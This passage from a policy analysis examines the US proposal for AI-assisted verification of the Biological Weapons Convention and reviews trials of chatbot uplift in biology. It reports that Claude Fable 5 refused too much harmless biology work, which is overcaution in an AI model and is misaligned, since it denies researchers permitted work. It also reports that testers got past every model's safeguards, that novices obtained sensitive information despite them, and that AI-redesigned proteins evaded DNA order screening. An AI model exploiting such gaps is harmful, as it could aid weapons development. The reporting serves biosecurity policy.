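The promise was unexpected because the United States had opposed formal verification for more than two decades. In the 1990s negotiators began work on a protocol under which states would declare certain facilities, receive visits and accept investigations of suspected breaches. The Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheat and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Lucas Fluegel of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described discussion of verification since then as "largely stagnant".

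The Obama administration did not revive the talks either. In her December 2009 address to states parties, *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation and Bioterrorism*, Under Secretary of State Ellen Tauscher stressed that small groups and individuals already had the means to do serious harm. Checks on governments would do little to find such people.

The American position reflected the view that the treaty cannot be verified with any confidence, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon and a small programme fits inside an ordinary building. According to *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), early efforts at control considered restricting breweries for this reason. AI does not remove this difficulty, because verification would still require establishing intent.

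The United States had softened its refusal somewhat by 2025. At the 2022 review conference, it joined the consensus that made compliance and verification a topic for the Working Group, although this meant agreeing to discuss verification, not offering to lead it. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference, later said it had broken a 21-year deadlock, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

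### From New York to Geneva

The United States (2025) then said in its general debate statement to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, that Trump had encouraged countries to join "a U.S.-led AI verification initiative". It also announced that it would introduce no resolutions that year, to save time and money. Other governments therefore had no American text on the initiative to vote on, amend or co-sponsor.

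On 22 October the United States (2025) broadened the proposal beyond AI and verification, urging countries to help pioneer "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation of the treaty. AI was now the most important of several tools.

The American mission in Geneva briefed several delegations a few days before the Working Group met in December. One attendee told Zanders that the initiative could keep people busy for a couple of years but had no substance or concrete vision. The United States did not submit a paper on the proposal at the session, although the chair's draft already provided for a group on compliance and verification.

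It held a side event instead, on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), allotted 90 minutes and began its list of questions with "What exactly is AI?". Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control and international security, gave the main speech. He said that AI could strengthen implementation of the treaty and "possibly support eventual verification measures". According to The Trench, his examples were:

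- improving the annual declarations and helping governments to fill them in
- flagging research that might be a problem
- helping governments to monitor supply chains, detect an incident early and trace its source
- screening orders for synthetic DNA

DiNanno addressed verification itself in his last paragraph, calling for "new thinking" but not mentioning AI. Speakers from the departments of War, Health and Human Services, and Energy then described uses for AI such as tracking pandemics in real time and developing drugs. When someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how AI could be prepared for verification and how anyone would know it worked, the speakers avoided the questions.

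Zanders was sceptical before the event and scathing afterwards, so his tone needs some discounting. But he quotes enough of DiNanno's speech to support his main complaint, that the event dealt at length with AI but barely with verification. Guthrie was kinder in CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025), taking DiNanno's attendance as a sign of political attention while noting that many aspects were unresolved.

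### What happened in 2026

In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 24 March 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) said that officials were trying to make the AI verification system a reality "in the very near term". A newly merged bureau for arms control and nonproliferation was working on it with other agencies. In his remarks on the Convention, DiNanno did not name a partner country, a sum of money or a pilot project. He also said that arms control treaties must be verifiable and enforceable to be effective, but his predecessors thought that nobody could verify the Convention.

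The American delegation was more cautious in the Working Group. In February it proposed that future talks on verification should focus on Article I, the ban itself, and Article II, which requires states to destroy any weapons they have or divert them to peaceful purposes. CBW Events reported that many delegations wanted a wider scope. Some wanted to include Article X, so that verification would also cover whether countries were sharing technology. Others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. In August the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

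The scope would determine what any AI system looks for. Under the American version it would search for weapons, while under the broader version some governments could also ask it to check refused export licences for breaches of Article X. The dispute over legal force is just as important, because a government with something to hide could decline to supply data if doing so were voluntary.

The AI proposal does not appear in Guthrie's reports on the February and August sessions. When the August session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran about attacks on medical and biological facilities. During that session, delegates settled most of the disputed wording on the scope of verification talks with a compromise that borrowed from Article I.

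On 24 September 2026, a year after the speech, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* described a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially on bioweapons. NTI was discussing the risks of AI rather than its use in verification, so it was not judging the proposal. Still, the phrase suggests that the proposal had not given the United States a reputation for leading on the subject.

### How such a system might work

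The United States has not described a design, so any account of one is partly guesswork. The system would presumably begin by collecting records, most obviously the annual declarations, which software could translate and put in a common format. It could add scientific papers, patents, reports of disease outbreaks, and customs data on fermenters and similar equipment.

The system would then look for records that are inconsistent with each other. For example, a country might declare no high-containment laboratory while its scientists publish experiments that would require one. Or an institute might buy far more nutrient broth than its declared vaccine production needs, and its researchers might stop publishing at about the same time. A language model could read the papers, while ordinary statistics would probably be enough for the trade figures. Disease reports could reveal an outbreak of an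 unusual strain near a laboratory, although most unusual outbreaks are natural.

Human analysts would then have to check the original documents, throw out mistakes such as a mistranslated form, and ask the government concerned for an explanation. In a treaty with inspectors, the remaining cases would go to them. The BWC has none, so another state would have to raise the matter itself under Article V or VI.

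Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* accepts that AI cannot create a verification regime that the members have not agreed to, but argues that it could build trust by improving how they collect, compare and interpret information. Most of DiNanno's examples fit this modest role. Flagging research comes closest to looking for violations, and he presented supply-chain monitoring as something for governments to do at home.

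Others suggested similar uses. Scientists at the 2024 rehearsal in Trieste thought that AI could summarise declarations, and SIPRI studied tools for laboratories and export controls. The Trench reported that after Trump's speech, NTI, James Revill of UNIDIR, Glenn Cross and Fluegel each published ideas on how AI might help with verification or declarations. *Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025), which a Pace University student read to the First Committee, welcomed the renewed attention to verification, including AI-based approaches, but said that it had to reinforce confidence and cooperation.

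### Why false alarms would outnumber real ones

Violations of the Convention are presumably rare, so even a very good detector could produce far more false alarms than correct detections. In a hypothetical example, ten of the world's 10,010 biological facilities worth checking hide weapons work, and the system flags 90% of the guilty facilities and 5% of the innocent ones. It would flag nine guilty facilities and 500 innocent ones.

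| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding weapons work | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Total | 509 | 9,501 | 10,010 |

Of the 509 flagged facilities, nine are guilty. A flag from this apparently accurate system is wrong more than 98% of the time.

In general, if *v* is the share of facilities in violation, *d* the share of violators the system catches and *f* the share of innocent facilities it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is *dv* / (*dv* + *f*(1 − *v*)). When *v* is tiny, the false alarm term, *f*(1 − *v*), is much larger than *dv*. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5%, would leave about 50 false alarms and nine correct flags, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

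A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates but relied on unrelated evidence, it would reduce the original 500 false alarms to about 25 and keep eight of the nine real cases. The evidence has to be unrelated because two programs that read the same faulty customs record will probably make the same mistake.

The example is a weaker objection if the system's output is used only to choose which facilities to examine. Analysts would then have 509 facilities to examine instead of 10,010. Problems arise if a government treats a flag as an accusation, or if nobody can follow it up. The system also fails to flag one guilty facility, and the government that runs that facility could cite the result as evidence of compliance.

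Nobody knows what the software's error rates would be in practice. There are few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from. The largest was Soviet and is decades old, and a modern programme might leave quite different traces. A government that knew what the software looked for could also arrange its records to avoid being flagged.

Mistakes can have serious consequences. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis describes the suspected weapons as biological, although the American accusation concerned an ingredient of nerve gas. The case is still relevant because the evidence came from a distance and no inspector had confirmed it on site.

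### Objections and possible replies

Guthrie raised two objections in a note of his own in CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). He asked whether states would trust an AI system when usually nobody can see how it arrived at a particular output. A government accused of a breach would certainly want to know why.

An AI system could point to two documents that contradict each other and leave the judgment to a human, who could read both without understanding the software. This works well when a declaration omits a laboratory, but badly for a suspicion score built from thousands of small clues, where AI would add the most over a careful clerk.

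Guthrie also asked whether the training data would include classified information, which might then leak. Leaving it out would protect secrets but exclude some of the best evidence. One compromise is to build the shared system only from declarations and public sources, while each government privately compares the results with its own intelligence. Smaller countries, which have little intelligence of their own, would then have to trust a larger country's account of what the classified evidence shows. American officials had a similar concern when they rejected the 2001 protocol, partly to protect secrets.

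Agreeing on who controls the system may be harder. Trump wanted something that "everyone can trust" and hoped that the UN could help, but his officials called the initiative "U.S.-led". The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, also rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI by international bodies. Accepting UN help is compatible in principle with that position, since running a program for one treaty is different from regulating AI. But a country on bad terms with the United States is unlikely to accept a judgement from software that the United States trains, updates and can switch off.

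Several governments could run separate models on the same public data and compare the results, or developers could publish the model for anyone to test. Publication would build trust but also show a violator what to avoid. An independent body could run the system, but the Convention has none beyond its small Implementation Support Unit. In August 2026 India proposed that any verification arrangement should apply in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner for all states parties". India was not responding to the AI plan, but a system controlled by one country would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

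A more basic problem is that the convention has no inspectors. Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action there, and the UN Secretary-General's investigation procedure covers alleged use of weapons, not a hidden laboratory. Supporters could reply that a government might voluntarily clear up a suspicion or invite visitors, and that future verification talks could agree on rules for both. AI would then assist a system that states parties still have to negotiate.

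The data are also uneven. Many states parties do not file declarations every year. The software has plenty to flag for a country that publishes a lot of research but almost nothing for a secretive one. It could treat missing data as suspicious, but a ministry may fail to file because it lacks staff.

### How other governments responded

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov quickly supported the use of AI to check compliance, calling it a positive step for transparency and trust, according to a short Devdiscourse news item, *Russia Backs Global Ban on Biological Weapons*. Russia is not known to have commented on the proposal at a BWC meeting, and the annual meeting in December had no general debate where it could have done so.

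China has long supported verification but did not take up the American plan, and no direct Chinese response to it is on record. In the October 2025 *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) called a verification mechanism the most effective means of ensuring compliance and welcomed "concrete proposals from all sides", but mentioned AI only in connection with chemical weapons. His remark about proposals can be read as an invitation to Washington to supply details, though he may have meant it generally. According to CBW Events, a Chinese policy paper of 27 November again called for a legally binding protocol.

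In the First Committee on 23 October, Iran asked for a compliance and verification protocol and said that the United States had blocked one for decades, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025). The shortened statement Iran read out did not refer to Trump's offer, and its written statement to the December meeting does not mention AI. Given its view of American policy, Iran has little reason to welcome an American substitute for the protocol.

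Britain gave the clearest response of any European state. The United Kingdom's *Thematic Debate on Other Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2025) welcomed Trump's remarks on the Convention and agreed that the time was right for an international effort to enforce it. It did not mention AI, though probably not for lack of interest, since the British government co-hosted a side event on AI and other tools for the treaty seven weeks later. In the First Committee, Norway praised the Working Group's proposals but did not refer to the American one. The European Union is not known to have responded as a group.

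South Korea said that Trump's initiative illustrated "the opportunities that AI presents in the military domain".

The Non-Aligned Movement has no known position on the proposal. In the First Committee, Thailand supported talks on a verification mechanism, and Nepal regretted that the Convention lacked one. Neither they nor Cuba mentioned the American plan, though Nepal expressed concern about the misuse of AI in weapons of mass destruction.

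Zanders wrote that the world had stayed silent apart from a few commentaries. That is a little too harsh, since Russia, Britain and South Korea all commented favourably within about a month. But none of them is known to have offered money, data or experts, and praising a plan that had no details committed them to little.

### The political profile of AI

This proposal gave AI its highest political profile in connection with the BWC up to the end of 2025. A president presented it to the General Assembly, and Under Secretary DiNanno travelled to Geneva to promote it. Zanders could recall only three earlier BWC meetings with an American visitor of that rank or higher: John Bolton in 2001, Tauscher in 2009 and Hillary Clinton in 2011. Those three spoke in the formal meetings, while DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime event.

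SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a summary of developments in 2025, also includes the proposal, alongside the deadlocks in the Working Group and the annual meeting. By contrast, before 2026 no head of government or minister is on record as raising worries about chatbots in connection with the Convention's meetings. Trump wanted verification because of risky laboratory research.

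AI reached this level mainly as a proposed tool for enforcing the ban. The United States raised the idea largely outside the formal proceedings, in speeches and at a side event, and never in a BWC working paper that other delegations would have had to answer.

The statement most comparable to Trump's is Secretary-General António Guterres's December 2026 warning to the Working Group about AI-enhanced biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he also said the Convention has no means of verifying compliance. Unlike Trump, Guterres addressed the negotiators directly, and he described AI as a threat. But he does not represent a state party, and his reported remarks were not specifically about chatbots.

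## Test results on AI and biology set against the record

Since 2023, researchers have run controlled trials of whether chatbots help people with biological work that could contribute to a weapon. No BWC document or speech found so far cites any of them. The first two trials, published in January 2024, showed no clear effect, so delegates had little to cite. They had more in 2025, when newer models gave people substantial help with written planning and two leading AI companies tightened their safeguards. Laboratory trials have shown much smaller effects. Delegates were ahead of the research on biological design models, discussing AI-altered pathogens two years before researchers made working viruses from AI-written genomes.

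### The trials of January 2024

These trials measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. A chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger, even if its answers look alarming. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), chatbots in a 2023 MIT classroom exercise needed only an hour to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest ways to obtain them, but the exercise had no internet-only group for comparison and so could not measure uplift.

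*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial by RAND, an American research organisation. Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Specialists scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*b*) and again for operational feasibility (*o*). The overall score was √(*bo*), so a plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This makes sense because an attack fails if either half fails.

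The teams with language models did not score significantly better. But the comparison group had only four teams, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in skill between teams probably mattered more than access to a model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, reported a larger trial. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

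In March, Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since it had tested only the writing of plans. Small trials that find no significant difference may also have missed a moderate one. Still, the best evidence available at the Working Group's August 2024 session had not shown that chatbots help much.

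### Written and computer-based tests since 2025

By 2025, written tests were giving different results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using a version of Claude without safeguards scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4.

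The British government's AI Security Institute found an effect in the same direction. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with an internet group. Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for example, would imply about 54% in the AI group.

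*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where experts had also been tested, novices with language models beat the experts, who had worked without AI. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

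The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them. The novices ignored good answers or failed to ask for them, so novices could gain more from the same models by learning to use them better.

RAND's publications reflect the change. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. It based this on examples of what models could do, not on a new controlled trial.

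The AI developer Reflection wanted to know whether releasing its model, Beam, would add to the risk from models that anyone could already use. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore compares plans that novices wrote using Beam with plans written using the Chinese model Kimi K3. The trial, from November 2026, was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

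### Laboratory trials

Laboratory evidence is scarcer because laboratory trials take months and need supervised space. Anthropic ran a pilot with eight people in 2024 and saw no uplift, partly because the tasks were basic and even participants with only the internet did well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another pilot, in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a simple genetic engineering exercise. The 2026 comparison includes a ten-person pilot, probably the same one, which showed a trend in favour of the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

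The largest trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading language models of the time without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the internet.

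Four of the 77 people with language models completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a gap just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

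The researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots turned novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.

In November 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined a choice of materials that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded at the hands-on stage, a rate of 41%, about twice what the original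 count implied.

The language models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result may therefore reflect the limits of that year's software as much as the difficulty of laboratory work. Only another laboratory trial could confirm this.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that novices using a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that heavier users were more likely to succeed. It published that finding without results for a comparison group. More determined participants may also have both asked more questions and worked harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavy use and success.

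### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Laboratory work is a series of steps, and a written test covers only some of them. Suppose a job has six steps and a novice has a 60% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If a chatbot raises the novice's chance to 90% on the two steps the written test covers, the chance of finishing rises to 0.9² × 0.6⁴, or about 10%. The written test would show a large improvement, but a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group would produce, on average, about four successes without the chatbot and eight with it, a difference that chance could easily hide.

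Some of the missing steps depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing or watching. Both groups in the 2025 trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests novices needed to see how things are done.

How people use the models matters too. Experts write most of the questions used to test models alone, and phrase them in precise technical terms. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model got 43.8% right on one virology troubleshooting test, while virologists got 22.1% in their own areas of expertise. A novice may not know how to phrase questions that precisely, or may not notice a wrong answer.

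Specialists still disagree about how much protection the practical barrier provides. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity professionals rely on it too heavily. Automation could also weaken the barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. But people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and nobody has shown that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

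### What AI companies decided

The main companies acted before the large laboratory trial reported its results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including software that checks questions and answers and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related information. It also added more than 100 security controls to guard against theft of the model. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model was capable enough to need these protections. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company worried about a novice terrorist and could not rule out the danger.

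OpenAI followed with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is dated 17 July, less than four weeks before the Working Group's August session. In it, OpenAI classed the product as "High" in biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) went further than OpenAI, reporting that the label meant the model could give novices meaningful help. OpenAI gave the same reason for how it classed GPT-5's reasoning model.

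By September 2026 Anthropic had moved from precaution to a finding of actual risk. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The public gets Fable, which has the stricter safeguards, while vetted users can apply for Mythos.

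Safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers, as Article X supporters might point out. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests because the model had been refusing too much harmless work, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The safeguards still blocked requests in fields such as virology and toxicology.

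The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, although this took its experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Safeguards on models that people can download are much easier to remove.

Most of the trials measured how much AI helped people with little or no training, but the known cases of possible misuse also involve scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026).

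### AI-designed genomes and proteins

Design models produced more striking laboratory results. In 2025, researchers used Evo and Evo 2, models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs worked. The researchers had started from a small, well-studied phage, and a later study found that working designs stayed close to known sequences. Nobody has published a case of a new AI-designed human pathogen that worked in the laboratory.

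The result nevertheless overtook the Trieste scientists' reassurance that protein design tools did not scale up to viruses.

In other research from 2025, scientists studied the software that DNA suppliers use to compare orders with known dangerous sequences, and found that some proteins redesigned with AI could pass the checks. Such a protein might keep a harmful function even though its sequence looks unfamiliar. This is a weakness in a safeguard, but it does not prove that anyone can make a weapon.

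Chan and colleagues also describe computer-based tests in which language-model agents outscored the median expert on several tasks, including ones related to order screening.

In 2022, researchers reported that a drug-discovery model could propose tens of thousands of toxic molecules when they set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, Nicole Wheeler's briefing in Trieste included examples of AI predicting highly toxic chemicals. She may have been referring to this work.

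### Dates of research and first references

In the table below, "none found" is weak evidence, because almost none of the national papers from these years have been searched. The third column gives the first main BWC session at which a delegate could have raised each result.

| Research or company decision | Date | Next session | First BWC-related reference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules | 2022 | November 2022 | Possibly Wheeler in Trieste, February 2024 |
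| MIT classroom exercise | 2023 | August 2023 | None found |
| RAND and OpenAI trials | January 2024 | August 2024 | None found |
| Anthropic strengthens safeguards | May 2025 | August 2025 | None found |
| OpenAI classes ChatGPT agent as "High" | July 2025 | August 2025 | None found |
| Anthropic publishes planning trials | September 2025 | December 2025 | None found |
| AI-designed phage genomes | 2025 | December 2025 | Probably the Working Group chair, August 2026 |
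| AI-redesigned proteins pass order screening | 2025 | December 2025 | None found |
| UK AI Security Institute's protocol result | Late 2025 | February 2026 | None found |
| Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial | February 2026 | August 2026 | None found |
| Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial | February 2026 | August 2026 | None found |
| Anthropic judges that its model could help make a known weapon | September 2026 | December 2026 | None found |

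Frederico Meyer's remark on AI-designed viruses, reported in CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), is the only probable reference to a result from 2025 or later. Meyer did not name a study, so he may have had other work in mind.

### Whether the meetings were slow

Until mid-2025, the case for caution was good. The two 2024 trials had found no significant effect, so text on chatbots would have been hard to justify. Results also changed direction in under two years, while text that a Review Conference adopts usually has to last five. Even now, the largest laboratory trial is inconclusive. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, discusses the gap between the tests and an estimate of actual danger.

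Delegations also had a legal reason to focus on other matters, because the Convention binds states, which can hire experts and probably gain less from a chatbot than an untrained person does. But Article IV obliges states to deal with misuse by private actors, and Chan and colleagues warn that even a modest improvement could matter in a programme that already has specialists and equipment.

Delegates had much less reason to stay silent after July 2025. By then two companies had said publicly that they could not rule out helping a novice, and had acted because of that uncertainty. Delegates could have asked one another what the companies' decisions meant for national law without waiting for proof. They also had time, because the August 2025 science debate ended early for lack of speakers. Three more Working Group sessions had taken place by August 2026, and observers reported no discussion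 of any of these chatbot findings.

The record on design models is better. The August 2023 debate took place well before the phage result, and if Meyer was referring to that result, he spoke within about a year of it.

Some governments knew far more than their delegations said in Geneva. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help produce biological weapons (Mouton et al.). Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

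Many smaller delegations have no such institute to consult. The scientists in Trieste suggested writing an introduction to AI for states parties, with definitions, examples and an account of what the tools could and could not do. They also wanted the future advisory body to review AI continuously, possibly as a standing agenda item.
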